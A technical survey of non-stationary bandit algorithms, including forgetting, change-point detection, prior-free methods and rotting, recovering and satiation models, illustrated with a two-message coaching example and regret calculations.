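Smooth drift allows an even simpler method. *Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits* (2023) compares a changing arm with one whose reward is constant. Its policy tries the changing arm at the start of each block until it has used up a fixed exploration budget, then switches to the constant arm for the rest of the block. The policy achieves the best possible rate for two degrees of smoothness.

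All these settings require an estimate of how much the rewards will change. A designer can also use a less demanding benchmark, as Chen and colleagues do when they compare the method with the best sequence that switches arms only a limited number of times. For a coach, that might be the best plan with one change of strategy per month. If the benchmark sequence has at most $S$ stretches, each using a single arm, and $S$ is small enough, tuned EXP3.S has regret of order $\sqrt{KST}$ up to logarithmic factors, even if the mean rewards change a great deal. The regret is low partly because the benchmark is weaker.

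### Forgetting when rewards depend on context

The relationships a contextual bandit learns, such as how recent step counts affect the response to a message, can also drift. In a linear bandit, the expected reward is $X_t^\top\theta_t$, where $X_t$ contains the $d$ features of the chosen message and the current situation, and $\theta_t$ contains their unknown coefficients. The path length $P$, the total distance $\theta_t$ moves during the run, replaces the variation budget. A generalized linear bandit passes $X_t^\top\theta_t$ through another function, for example to turn it into a probability of success.

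Wang, Zhao and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits and MDPs*, estimate the coefficients by weighted least squares:

$$\hat\theta_t=\arg\min_\theta\left\{\lambda\|\theta\|^2+\sum_{s=1}^{t-1}\gamma^{t-1-s}\left(X_s^\top\theta-r_s\right)^2\right\}$$

Here $r_s$ is the observed reward and $\lambda$ discourages extreme coefficients when there is little data. As in discounted UCB, the method adds an uncertainty bonus to each predicted reward and chooses the arm with the highest sum. An earlier algorithm of this type had to maintain two $d\times d$ matrices because its analysis measured errors from drift and noise differently. Wang and colleagues measured both with one matrix, which makes the method simpler and no less accurate.

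Their regret bound for linear rewards, with an effective memory of $m=1/(1-\gamma)$, is of order

$$Pm^{3/2}+\frac{dT}{\sqrt m}$$

up to logarithmic factors. The first term is the cost of stale data and the second the cost of noise. The best memory is $\sqrt{dT/P}$, which gives a regret of order $d^{3/4}P^{1/4}T^{3/4}$. For generalized linear rewards, the new analysis improves the best rate for weighted methods from $P^{1/5}T^{4/5}$ to $P^{1/4}T^{3/4}$.

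Three earlier papers, one using a window, one weights and one restarts, reported the better rate $P^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ for linear rewards, but their proofs shared a gap. Correcting it worsened the rate to $P^{1/4}T^{3/4}$. Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026) recover $P^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ with a different method in *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions*, even if the available options change from round to round.

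They divide the run into blocks and treat drift within a block as model misspecification. If $\theta_t$ moves by $P_I$ during a block and the feature vectors have length at most $L$, a model with fixed coefficients is off by at most $LP_I$ for any option. Some existing algorithms tolerate such errors without being given their size. In a block of $n$ rounds, their regret is about $\sqrt n$ from learning plus $nLP_I$ from the error, ignoring the number of features. Summing over blocks gives the same trade-off as for separate arms, and therefore the same rate. For general sets of options, Hu and colleagues run several copies of an algorithm, each set for a different amount of error, and a master algorithm learns which copy to follow. The block length still depends on $P$. If $P$ is unknown, another bandit algorithm can choose the length, which adds some regret.

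*Nonstationary Generalized Linear Bandits with Discounted Online Mirror Descent* (Lee and Oh, 2026) reduces the amount of computation instead. Most earlier methods for generalized linear rewards refit the model to stored observations in every round. Lee and Oh's algorithm updates the current coefficients using only the latest response and one matrix that summarizes past rounds, giving older ones less weight. Its time and memory per round don't grow with the number of rounds, and its regret has the same $P^{1/4}T^{3/4}$ rate as the weighted method. In simulations of 5,000 rounds with 30 arms, it had lower regret than all the alternatives they tested, both under gradual drift and after one abrupt change. Refitting a model to a few hundred responses from a single user takes little computation, so the reduction matters more if a coach pools responses from many thousands of people.

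### When the coach's choices cause the change

These guarantees assume that the changes don't depend on what the method chooses. Garivier and Moulines define an arm's reward by the round, not by how often the method has chosen that arm before. Lee and Oh assume that the coefficients follow a path independent of the noise in the rewards. Hu and colleagues require a path fixed before the first round.

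Exposure-driven change violates this assumption, and it can also exhaust the variation budget. Suppose each use lowers a message's mean by $\delta$ and rest restores it, so that some mean moves by about $\delta$ in almost every round. The total variation is then about $\delta T$. Substituting this for $V$ gives

$$(K\delta T)^{1/3}T^{2/3}=(K\delta)^{1/3}\,T$$

The bound is now linear in $T$, so it no longer guarantees that the average loss per round shrinks as the coach keeps running. The bound can grow this fast only if messages also recover their effect, because a mean between 0 and 1 cannot keep falling by a fixed amount. If messages only wear out, the total variation is at most the number of arms.

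In the two-message example, A has a 0.60 chance of success when rested, 0.45 after one round of rest and 0.20 immediately after another A, while B always has 0.40. If the coach alternates the two messages, A's mean moves between 0.45 and 0.20, a change of 0.25 in every round. The restart formula then gives blocks of four rounds, which are too short to learn much from. If the coach only sends B, nothing changes and $V$ is zero. Because $V$ depends on the coach's behavior, a designer cannot estimate it from the user alone.

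A linear bound doesn't prove that a method will do badly. Besbes and colleagues' worst case involves unpredictable changes, whereas habituation and recovery may follow a regular pattern that a coach could learn. But the benefit of learning it would not show up in dynamic regret. The alternating coach sends A when A's chance is 0.45 and B when A's chance is 0.20, so it always picks the message that is currently more likely to succeed and has zero dynamic regret after the start. It averages 0.425 successes per round. Sending A every third round and B in the others would average (0.60 + 0.40 + 0.40)/3, or 0.467. Over a year, the alternating coach would have about 15 fewer successes, a loss that dynamic regret doesn't count.

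Hu and colleagues' method can handle part of this, because it lets the available options and their features depend on past choices. For example, it allows a cap on how often an advertiser may show the same ad. A coach could block A for two days after each use, or include the time since A's last use as a feature. The coefficients could then stay constant while the prediction for A rises and falls. The benchmark would still be the best next message given the coach's own past choices, so it would not favor resting A for a second round.

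### Sliding-window UCB on the two-message example

The same example shows how sliding-window UCB behaves when it doesn't track rest. Suppose the window covers 20 rounds and the last 20 messages were all B. To keep the calculation simple, we replace each random response with its chance of success, so a rested A always scores 0.60. We set $\xi$ to 0.02, which makes the bonus one-fifth as large as in Garivier and Moulines's simulations. Lee and Oh scaled down the uncertainty bonuses in their experiments by the same fraction because the theoretical ones were too conservative.

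| Round | A's average in the window | A's average plus bonus | B's average plus bonus | Choice | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No trials | Unlimited | 0.45 | A | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.46 | A | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.46 | A | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.46 | A | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.46 | B | 0.40 |
| 24 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.46 | B | 0.40 |
| 25 | No trials | Unlimited | 0.45 | A | 0.60 |

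The method uses the first score of 0.60 to estimate A's next score, so it sends A three more times while repetition has weakened its effect. It then sends B from round 5 to round 24. A's effect has fully recovered by round 7, but its average falls because the good result from round 1 is the first to leave the window. The coach returns to A in round 25, when the last of the old results has dropped out, and the cycle starts again.

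The coach leaves A unused for 10 rounds at a time with a 10-round window and for 39 with a 40-round window, although A always needs two rounds of rest. The average score is 0.385 with a window of 10 rounds, 0.383 with 20 and 0.391 with 40, all below the 0.40 the coach would get by sending only B.

A larger bonus makes the coach return to A sooner, whether or not A has recovered. With $\xi$ at 0.5 and a window of 20, the coach would send A about six times in every 20 rounds even if A's average were stuck at 0.20. With random responses, the cycle would also be less regular, because a run of bad luck with B could make the coach return to A early. Discounted UCB forgets old data gradually but has the same problem. While A is idle, its weighted mean stays the same and its bonus grows at a rate set by the forgetting factor, whether A needs two days or two months to recover.

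## Detecting changes and restarting

A designer who sets a forgetting factor, a window or a restart schedule has to guess how fast responses will change. A learner can avoid this guess by testing its data for changes and restarting only when it detects one. Researchers call a method prior-free if it needs no estimate of the number, size or timing of the changes. Such a method can keep all its data through a long stable period, when a fixed window would discard most of it. But changes are harder to detect when the data come from one person, who supplies few responses.

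### The generalized likelihood ratio test

*Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2019) adds a change detector to a standard bandit algorithm. The detector, the generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) test, uses the responses to one arm since the last restart to compare the hypothesis that the arm's success rate stayed the same with the hypothesis that it changed once.

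For $n$ responses, the test tries every possible split into the first $s$ and the remaining $n-s$, and keeps the highest score:

$$\mathrm{GLR}(n)=\max_{1\le s<n}\Big[s\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat\mu_{1:s},\hat\mu_{1:n})+(n-s)\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat\mu_{s+1:n},\hat\mu_{1:n})\Big]$$

Here $\hat\mu_{1:s}$ is the success rate before the split, $\hat\mu_{s+1:n}$ the rate after it, and $\hat\mu_{1:n}$ the overall rate. The function

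$$\mathrm{kl}(x,y)=x\ln\frac{x}{y}+(1-x)\ln\frac{1-x}{1-y}$$

is zero when $x$ and $y$ are equal and grows as they move apart. The test fires when the score reaches $\ln(n^{3/2}/\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the chance of a false alarm that the designer will accept.

Suppose a message succeeded eight times in its first ten trials and three times in the next ten. The split in the middle scores 2.65, so the data are about 14 times as likely under two rates as under one. With $\delta$ at 0.05, the threshold for 20 responses is 7.49, or a likelihood ratio of about 1,800. The threshold is so high because the test tries every split again after every response, which makes it more likely that one will look like a change by chance. Besson and colleagues proved that a somewhat higher threshold keeps the false-alarm rate below $\delta$, but they recommend this one based on simulations.

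Earlier detectors for bandits needed the size of the smallest change as an input. The GLR test doesn't, although it still assumes that responses are independent of each other.

### What to reset, and why idle arms need testing

When the test signals a change, the learner can discard the data on that arm alone (a local restart) or on all arms (a global restart). A local restart makes sense if one message has lost its effect through repetition, and a global restart makes sense if the user has changed jobs. In the simulations of Besson and colleagues, the two did about equally well, with a slight advantage for global restarts.

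The test can only detect a change in an arm that the learner keeps choosing, and a good bandit algorithm rarely goes back to a message that did badly. Besson and colleagues therefore add forced exploration, a fixed schedule on which the learner tries every arm regardless of its record. The share of rounds spent on it is

$$\alpha_k=\sqrt{\frac{kK\ln T}{T}}$$

for $K$ arms and $T$ rounds, where $k$ starts at 1 and rises by one with each restart. More detected changes thus lead to more checking. For four messages over a year, the share starts at about 25%, and each message gets at least one trial every 15 days.

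Frequent exploration means sending many messages that seem inferior, which is wasteful if nothing changes. Qian and Wei (2026) describe this trade-off in *Achieving Optimal Static and Dynamic Regret Simultaneously in Bandits with Deterministic Losses*. If the rewards are constant within each of $S$ periods, a learner generally has to explore at a rate of about $\sqrt{S/T}$ to achieve the best possible dynamic regret. At a lower rate, it discovers improvements in neglected arms too late. But any rate above about $1/\sqrt T$ can push its regret against a single fixed arm above the best possible level. Ignoring constants and the number of arms, these rates are 12% and 5% of rounds for a year of daily messages with five periods.

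In the simulations, on randomly generated problems with five arms and 20,000 rounds, klUCB, a refinement of UCB1 that does not account for change, had an average regret of 515. Adding the GLR test with global restarts and the full amount of forced exploration raised it to 611. With a tenth of the forced exploration, regret fell to 252. The best arm never changed in some of the problems, so the extra checking was wasted there.

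### From 0.60 to 0.45 at one message a day

Suppose a message's success rate falls from 0.60 to 0.45, and that the coach has as many responses from before the fall as from after it. If the observed rates match the true ones, the overall rate is 0.525. Each pair of responses, one from before and one from after, then adds

$$\mathrm{kl}(0.60,0.525)+\mathrm{kl}(0.45,0.525)\approx 0.0226$$

to the score. With $m$ responses on each side and $\delta=0.05$, the test fires when

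$$0.0226\,m\ge 1.5\ln(2m)+3.0$$

which requires $m$ to be about 600. Random variation would make the test fire somewhat earlier or later.

The table compares this with two easier cases. In one, the coach already has 3,000 responses from before the fall. In the other, the designer knows the date of the possible change and runs a single conventional test, with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the fall.

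| Test | Responses before the fall | Responses after the fall | Days to collect them, sending this message daily | Days, sending it one day in four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLR test, equal data | 600 | 600 | 600 | 2,400 |
| GLR test, long history | 3,000 | 375 | 375 | 1,500 |
| Single test, known date | 173 | 173 | 173 | 692 |

A coach that sends one message a day to one user is therefore unlikely to detect this fall within a year. Even if it sent the same message every day and the fall came halfway through the year, the score would reach only about 4.1, below the threshold of 11.8. A message sent only in forced trials, once every 15 days, would take almost 25 years to collect 600 responses.

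Larger changes take far fewer responses to detect, because the number needed is roughly proportional to one over the square of the change. A fall from 0.60 to 0.20 takes about 59 responses before the change and 59 after. Pooling responses across users also speeds detection, since a thousand users who each get the message one day in four supply 600 responses in less than three days. But if each user tires of the message on a different date, the pooled rate falls gradually instead of showing a clear break, and a designer would do better to line up the responses by number of exposures than by date.

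Detecting changes can reduce regret even when some changes are missed. In a simulation by Besson and colleagues with three arms and four changes over 20,000 rounds, the GLR method restarted only about twice on average. Its regret was 460, against 998 for klUCB alone and 465 for a sliding-window method tuned to the true number of changes. Their regret guarantee did not apply to this simulation because it requires changes to be much further apart.

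### AdSwitch and MASTER

*Adaptively Tracking the Best Bandit Arm* (Auer, Gajane and Ortner, 2019) introduced AdSwitch, the first algorithm to achieve a nearly optimal regret bound without being tuned to the number of changes. It keeps a set of good arms, discards any that are clearly worse, and sometimes samples discarded arms again. If it detects a change in any arm, it restarts. According to the slides *Regret Bounds for Switching Bandits*, its regret with $L$ changes is at most of order $\sqrt{(L+1)KT\log T}$.

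AdSwitch's proof depends on how the algorithm rechecks discarded arms. It draws a possible size of change, $\Delta$, at random, with small sizes less likely because they take longer to check. It then chooses the arm about $1/\Delta^2$ times in a row, enough to reveal a change of that size. For a change of 0.15, that is about 44 times, ignoring constant factors. A coach could hardly send a user the same message that many times in a row, and the result would be misleading if the message loses its effect with repetition. In the two-message example, a long run of A would keep its success rate at 0.20 and appear to confirm that discarding A was right.

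AdSwitch also performed poorly in the one comparison that Besson and colleagues could run. They used a simplified version because the original needs so much computation. Over 5,000 rounds, its regret was 1,339, compared with 199 for the GLR method and 270 for klUCB, which ignores change.

Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, proposed a more general method, MASTER. It is a black-box reduction, meaning that it wraps a procedure for handling change around almost any algorithm that works well when the environment is nearly stationary, including UCB-type bandits. It also works for MDPs.

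MASTER runs several copies of the algorithm on different timescales. It divides a block of $2^n$ rounds into slots of every length $1, 2, 4, \dots, 2^n$ and gives each slot of length $2^m$ a copy with probability $\rho(2^n)/\rho(2^m)$, where $\rho(t)$ bounds the algorithm's average loss per round over $t$ rounds. If $\rho(t)$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt t$, each of the 64 slots of length 16 in a block of 1,024 rounds gets a copy with probability 1/8, so about eight of them do. In each round, the copy with the shortest slot chooses the arm while the others pause. Short copies start without data and try every arm again, which serves as forced exploration.

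Each copy produces an optimistic estimate of the best available reward, and two tests then use these estimates to detect changes. The first fires if a copy finishes with an average reward far above the lowest estimate in the block, a sign that some option has improved. The second fires if the estimates have been far above the rewards received, a sign that the current choices have become worse. The algorithm restarts if either test fires. Up to logarithmic factors, its published regret bound is the smaller of the best rates for abrupt changes and for a variation budget, and it doesn't need to know the number of changes or the budget in advance.

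### Whether prior-free methods work at realistic scales

"Far above" turns out to be the problem. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, worked out the thresholds with their constants. The first test requires a difference of at least

$$54(\log_2 T+1)\ln(T/\delta)\,\rho(2^m)$$

and the second uses 18 in place of 54, with $\rho$ evaluated at the time since the block began. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so neither difference can exceed 1. For a year of daily messages, the thresholds are at least 159 and 53. Gerogiannis and colleagues proved that neither test can fire unless the run has at least 1.24 billion rounds, or 143 billion for a two-armed bandit with the settings that Wei and Luo proposed. The regret bound is higher than the largest possible loss for runs of up to $4\times10^{14}$ rounds.

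In their simulations of 100,000 rounds with five arms, MASTER likewise detected no changes in any setting. It performed about as well as a bandit algorithm that restarted at random in 5% of rounds. In a setting with 101 evenly spaced changes of moderate size, the GLR method of Besson and colleagues declared 69 changes on average. So MASTER fails because of its thresholds, and other prior-free methods can work.

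The theory behind MASTER is now in doubt as well. In *DARLING* (2026), Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli report an error in the proof of MASTER's regret bound. The proof treats the random decisions to start copies as independent of whether the block is still running. But a copy can trigger a restart and end the block, so knowing that the block is still running changes the probabilities of those decisions. The three researchers see no easy repair. The bound may be true even so, and Lee and Oh (2026) still list it as established. Whether or not it holds, the constants are too large for MASTER to be useful to a coach.

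### Counting only the changes that matter

A detector that restarts after every real change can restart too often. If the second-best message becomes the third-best, the coach should keep sending the best one, and discarding its data would only make it relearn which message that is. Suk and Kpotufe (2022), in *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits*, therefore asked whether a learner can do better when few of the changes are severe.

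They count a change only when it leaves no arm safe to keep using. An arm stops being safe once there is a stretch of $n$ rounds in which choosing it every time would have lost at least $\sqrt{Kn}$ in total, compared with the best arm in each round. A significant shift occurs when every arm has become unsafe since the previous shift. A learner would lose about $\sqrt{Kn}$ anyway by learning from scratch which arm is best, so restarting before that point adds more loss than it prevents. Their algorithm achieves regret of order $\sqrt{K(S+1)T}$, up to logarithmic factors, without knowing $S$, which now counts only significant shifts.

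With four messages, one that is constantly 0.20 below the best becomes unsafe after 100 days, because $0.20\times100=\sqrt{4\times100}$. A gap of 0.10 takes 400 days, so by this standard a coach with one user and a one-year program can ignore a change that leaves its usual message 0.10 behind. The detection times above are therefore less discouraging, since many of the changes that a daily coach cannot detect are also too small to justify restarting.

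### Detection-augmented learning

Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*, generalize the approach of Besson and colleagues. Detection-augmented learning (DAL) combines three replaceable parts: a bandit algorithm for stationary problems, a change detector such as the GLR test, and a schedule of forced exploration. When the detector fires, DAL resets the bandit algorithm and the detector's data.

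Forced exploration need not cover every option if the reward depends linearly on an option's features. It is enough to monitor a set of options whose rewards determine those of all the others. For example, if the reward for each of the Fitbit coach's 12 combinations of theme and delivery time is the sum of a theme effect and a time effect, monitoring such a set of seven will reveal a change in any of the 12.

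The regret bound for DAL adds the regret from forced exploration to the regret from running the stationary algorithm afresh in each stable period. It covers abrupt changes that are large enough to detect and far enough apart for the detector to collect its data, but not gradual drift.

Gerogiannis and colleagues tested drift by simulation instead. They let the coefficients of three reward models take a small random step in every round, and compared DAL with WeightUCB, the weighted least-squares method of Wang, Zhao and Zhou. WeightUCB had an advantage because it received the true amount of variation in each run. DAL still did much better when the steps were small. At the smallest step size, WeightUCB's regret was 7.3 times as high as DAL's for one generalized linear model and 3.4 times as high for another. With larger steps, WeightUCB did better than DAL in the linear model and in one of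 the other two, and came within 3–4% of it in the third.

Their explanation is that slow drift looks almost stationary over the learner's recent data, so DAL can use all of that data and restart once the small changes have added up, while WeightUCB continuously discounts older data. Fast drift makes the estimates wrong before there is enough evidence to trigger the detector. This explanation is plausible, but it is an interpretation of the simulations and does not follow from the theorem.

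DAL also had the lowest regret, or close to it, on most benchmarks built from real data, which included news clicks, advertising and clinical-trial records. These data existed before the algorithm ran, so its choices could not tire anyone. In simulations with 50,000 rounds and an average of 9.3 changes, DAL detected 5.1 of the changes, after an average delay of 1,624 rounds. Directing the forced trials toward arms that already showed signs of change raised the number detected to 6.3 and cut the delay to 1,030 rounds, which is still almost three years of daily messages.

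### Predictive sampling

All these methods explore first and then check whether what they learned is out of date. Predictive sampling, which Yueyang Liu, Benjamin Van Roy and Kuang Xu proposed in 2022, takes into account how long information will stay useful before exploring to get it. The faster an arm's reward changes, the sooner information about it goes out of date, so it is worth giving up less reward to learn about that arm.

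Thompson sampling gives an arm with an uncertain success rate many trials even if the answer will soon be useless. Predictive sampling draws an imaginary sequence of future rewards for each arm instead of a success rate. It then calculates each arm's expected next reward given those future rewards and chooses the arm with the highest result.

Suppose message 1 always succeeds with probability 0.6, while message 2 gets a new success rate every morning, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Thompson sampling draws a rate above 0.6 for message 2 on 40% of days and sends it, although its average is only 0.5 and today's response gives no information about tomorrow's rate. Under predictive sampling, the imaginary future rewards give no information about today's rate, so the estimate for message 2 stays at 0.5 and the coach never sends it.

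If message 2's rate never changed, an endless sequence of future rewards would reveal it exactly, and predictive sampling would behave like Thompson sampling. The faster the rate changes, the less predictive sampling explores. The designer has to supply a probability model of how rewards change, which prior-free methods try to do without. In this model, the changes also don't depend on the learner's choices.

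### Restarts and a message that recovers

Exposure-driven change is a problem for any method that explores neglected arms to see whether they have improved. Qian and Wei proved that no algorithm can achieve the best regret against both a fixed arm and a changing benchmark if the rewards may depend on its past choices. In their worst case, an arm becomes good while the learner neglects it and turns bad again as soon as the learner tries it. If the changes don't depend on the learner, it can exploit an arm that has improved, and the gains help offset the losses from exploration. For that case, Qian and Wei found an algorithm that achieves the best regret against both benchmarks, provided the rewards are noiseless and the number of changes is known in advance.

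A message that recovers with rest and wears out with use behaves much like that worst case. In the two-message example, A is always rested when the coach makes a forced trial of it every 15 days, so its success rate in those trials is 0.60. The bandit algorithm therefore estimates a higher success rate for A than for B and starts sending A daily, which lowers A's rate to 0.20. If the test collects enough responses to detect the drop, it dates the change to the day the coach itself switched to sending A daily. The restart then deletes the record of when the coach sent A, which is the only evidence that spacing explains the difference.

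## Models in which use and rest change an arm's reward

The models below predict the next response from the record of when the coach sent each message. The coach estimates a function that relates this record to the expected response, rather than one average per message. The function stays fixed, so responses from the first month remain useful in the sixth. Depending on the model, the function uses how often the coach has sent a message, how long ago it last sent it, or how often it has sent similar ones.

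### Rewards that only fall with use

Levine, Crammer and Mannor introduced the simplest model in *Rotting Bandits* (2017). An arm's mean reward is $\mu_i(n)$, where $n$ is the number of times the arm has been used. The mean reward never rises as $n$ grows, and resting the arm does not change it.

If the coach knows these functions, it should always send the message with the highest current mean, as Heidari, Kearns and Roth proved in 2016. Suppose message X would succeed with probability 0.60, 0.50 and 0.30 on its first three uses, and message Y with probability 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35. Over four rounds, no schedule can expect more than 1.95 successes, the sum of the four highest values. Sending the best message each time gives X, X, Y, Y, which reaches that maximum. Holding a message back gains nothing because its success probability changes only when the coach sends it.

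A learner that doesn't know the functions has to decide how many old responses to average. Seznec, Locatelli and colleagues (2018) proposed an algorithm called FEWA in *Rotting bandits are not harder than stochastic ones*. In each round, it compares the arms' latest rewards, then the averages of their latest two, latest three, and so on. At each step, it drops any arm whose average is below the highest by more than noise could explain. It stops when the average includes every reward recorded for one of the remaining arms, and chooses that arm. The short windows let it detect a sharp recent fall in an arm's reward, while the longer ones let it detect a small but lasting gap between arms.

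With noise level $\sigma$ and no single drop larger than $L$, the expected regret is at most

$$13\sigma\left(\sqrt{KT}+K\right)\sqrt{\ln T}+2KL$$

Apart from the logarithm, this is the best possible rate even for arms that never change. For four messages and 365 daily yes-or-no responses, the bound on lost successes is about 670. Only 365 successes are possible, so this bound, like the earlier ones, guarantees nothing for one person.

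In their later work on rested and restless arms, Seznec and colleagues replaced the filtering with a single score per arm. Their algorithm, RAW-UCB, chooses the arm with the highest value of

$$\min_{h\le n_i}\left(\hat\mu_i^h+\sqrt{\frac{2\alpha\sigma^2\ln t}{h}}\right)$$

where $\hat\mu_i^h$ is the average of the arm's last $h$ rewards, $n_i$ is its number of uses and $\alpha$ is a constant of at least 4. If rewards only fall, any past average is at least as high as the next reward, apart from noise. Each window therefore gives a valid upper bound, and the algorithm can use the lowest. Suppose a message succeeded 60% of the time over its first 100 uses and 20% over the next 100. At round 400, the full record gives a bound of about 0.64 and the last 100 uses give 0.55, so the score is at most 0.55.

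RAW-UCB achieves near-optimal regret whether an arm's reward declines from use or from outside drift, as long as the two don't occur together, and it doesn't need the cause as an input. It assumes that an idle arm cannot improve, so it needs no forced exploration. That assumption makes it unsuitable for a message that recovers with rest. After a run of poor responses, the message's score stays low, and during rest it rises only through the slow growth of $\ln t$.

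### Planning ahead when rest restores a message

In the two-message example, a greedy coach always sends the message most likely to succeed in the current round. It alternates between A and B and averages 0.425 successes per round, while the cycle A, B, B averages 0.467.

The greedy coach returns to A too early. After one round of rest, A's chance of success is 0.45 against B's 0.40, so sending A instead of B gains 0.05 over two rounds, or 0.025 per round. After a second round of rest, A's chance rises to 0.60, so sending it gains 0.20 over three rounds, or about 0.067 per round. Under the rotting model, rest could not have raised A's chance of success.

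Dynamic regret doesn't count this mistake, because it compares each choice only with the best message at that moment, given the method's own history. Policy regret compares the whole run with the best schedule, which produces a history of its own. Write $\mu_a(h)$ for the mean reward of arm $a$ after a history $h$ of earlier choices, and $I_t$ for the arm the method chooses in round $t$. Then

$$R^{\text{policy}}_T=\max_{a_1,\dots,a_T}\sum_{t=1}^T\mu_{a_t}(a_{1:t-1})-\mathbb E\sum_{t=1}^T\mu_{I_t}(I_{1:t-1})$$

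The table applies both measures to 365 rounds, starting with A fully rested.

| Schedule | Long-run average | Expected successes | Dynamic regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.20 | 73.4 | 72.8 | 97.0 |
| Always B | 0.40 | 146.0 | 73.0 | 24.4 |
| Best message of the moment | 0.425 | 155.3 | 0 | 15.1 |
| A, B, B | 0.467 | 170.4 | 6.1 | 0 |

Always sending B earns twice as much as always sending A, but its dynamic regret is no lower. The best schedule has higher dynamic regret than the greedy one, because in every third round it sends B when sending A would earn 0.45. Tuning a coach to minimize dynamic regret would therefore move it away from the best schedule.

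Finding the best schedule over a whole year usually takes too much computation. *Recovering Bandits* (Pike-Burke and Grünewälder, 2019) therefore uses lookahead regret, which compares every block of $d$ choices with the best block from the same starting point. With $d=1$ this equals dynamic regret, and when $d$ equals the total number of choices, $T$, it covers the full run.

A short lookahead may not help. In the two-message example, a coach that plans two rounds at a time soon settles on sending B and then A in every block, the same alternation as the greedy policy. Planning three rounds at a time leads to B, B, A and the full 0.467. A coach that plans two rounds ahead but replans after every round may never send A. When A is rested, "A now, B next" and "B now, A next" both have a predicted total of 1.00, and a coach that breaks the tie in favor of B will face the same tie in the next round.

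### Messages that are unavailable after use

*Blocking Bandits* (Basu, Sen and colleagues, 2019) simplifies recovery to a waiting period. An arm's mean reward $\mu_i$ is constant, but after each use the arm is unavailable for a fixed number of rounds. If a designer blocks A for two rounds after each use, the greedy rule produces the sequence A, B, B without planning.

Greedy choice does not always work this well. Suppose messages 1 and 2 always succeed but are unavailable for three rounds after use, message 3 is almost as good and is unavailable for one round, and message 4 never works. The greedy rule sends 1, 2 and 3, then has only message 4 available, so it earns about three-quarters of the maximum. Repeating the order 1, 3, 2, 3 avoids message 4. Basu and colleagues proved that in the long run greedy choice earns at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible total. Choosing the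 available message with the highest ratio of reward to waiting time can do far worse, earning only about $1/(K-1)$ of the maximum with $K+1$ arms.

Computing the best schedule is hard even with known rewards, because the problem includes pinwheel scheduling, in which each task must recur within its own deadline. The learning algorithm therefore imitates the greedy rule by choosing the available arm with the highest upper confidence bound. Its regret relative to 63% of the optimum grows only logarithmically. Blocking also reduces the reward lost to exploration, since the learner must try the next-best arm while the best one is blocked.

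*Combinatorial Blocking Bandits with Stochastic Delays* (Atsidakou, Papadigenopoulos and colleagues, 2021) extends the approach to random waiting times and several choices per round. In both versions the learner can see which arms are available. But people don't indicate when a message has become available again, so the designer has to set the waiting period. If it is too short, the message is still worn out when it returns, which the model cannot represent.

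### Rewards that depend on time since last use

In a more flexible model, the reward is a function $f_i(z)$ of the number of rounds $z$ since arm $i$ was last used. Message A has $f(0)=0.20$, $f(1)=0.45$ and $f(z)=0.60$ from $z=2$ on.

Immorlica and Kleinberg called such arms recharging bandits in 2018. They assumed that rewards rise with rest, by less and less each round, and never jump. Laforgue and colleagues report that greedy choice earns at least half the optimum under these conditions. A better planner can come within any chosen fraction $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, as *Last Switch Dependent Bandits with Monotone Payoff Functions* (2023) explains. Message A narrowly fails the conditions because its reward straight after use, 0.20, counts as the first gain, and the next gain is larger, at 0.25. *Offline Planning and Online Learning under Recovering Rewards* (2021) requires only that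 rest never lowers the reward and that recovery ends after a finite time. Message A meets both requirements.

The simplest way to learn $f_i$ is to treat each combination of message and rest period as a separate arm. With ten messages and rest periods from 0 to 30 days, that makes 310 arms. Pike-Burke and Grünewälder instead put a Gaussian process prior on each $f_i$. This is a probability distribution over curves in which nearby rest periods tend to have similar rewards, so a response after five days of rest also helps estimate the reward after four or six. The curves can take any smooth shape, including one that rises and then falls because the user has forgotten the message.

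The algorithm lists the possible sequences of arms for the next $d$ rounds and adds up the estimated rewards along each. The UCB version adds a bonus for the uncertainty of the total, and the Thompson sampling version draws a random reward curve for each arm. Both versions then play the best sequence and update their estimates. If no arm may appear twice in a sequence, the lookahead regret is of order $\sqrt{KT}$ up to logarithmic factors. Allowing repeats multiplies this regret by about $\sqrt d$, because the learner must commit to an arm's second play before it can use the response to the first.

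The number of possible sequences grows quickly with the number of rounds, and thirty arms over four rounds give 810,000. A planner that extends only the most promising sequences found the best one after examining about 5,000.

In simulations of 1,000 rounds with S-shaped recovery curves, the two versions earned total rewards of 462 and 463. An algorithm based on the ROGUE model of habituation earned 446, and one that treated each combination as a separate arm earned 243. The methods looked only one round ahead in these runs, so the results show how well they learn the curves but provide little evidence about the value of planning. The learner must be given the noise level, the longest relevant rest period and the smoothness of the curves. Duolingo has used a recovering bandit for its practice reminders.

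Time since last use is a crude summary of exposure. A model that relies on it alone assumes that a user who received a message on each of the last ten days is as tired of it as a user who received it only yesterday.

### Satiation that builds up and fades

Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, keep a running total instead. Each arm has a satiation level $s_t$, which starts at zero and follows

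$$s_{t+1}=\rho\,(s_t+u_t)+\text{noise},\qquad \text{reward}=b-\lambda s_t$$

where $u_t$ is 1 if the coach sends the message in round $t$ and 0 otherwise. The base reward is $b$, the retention factor $\rho$ sets how slowly satiation fades, and $\lambda$ sets how much it hurts. Each consecutive use lowers the reward by less than the one before, and each round of rest restores less than the one before.

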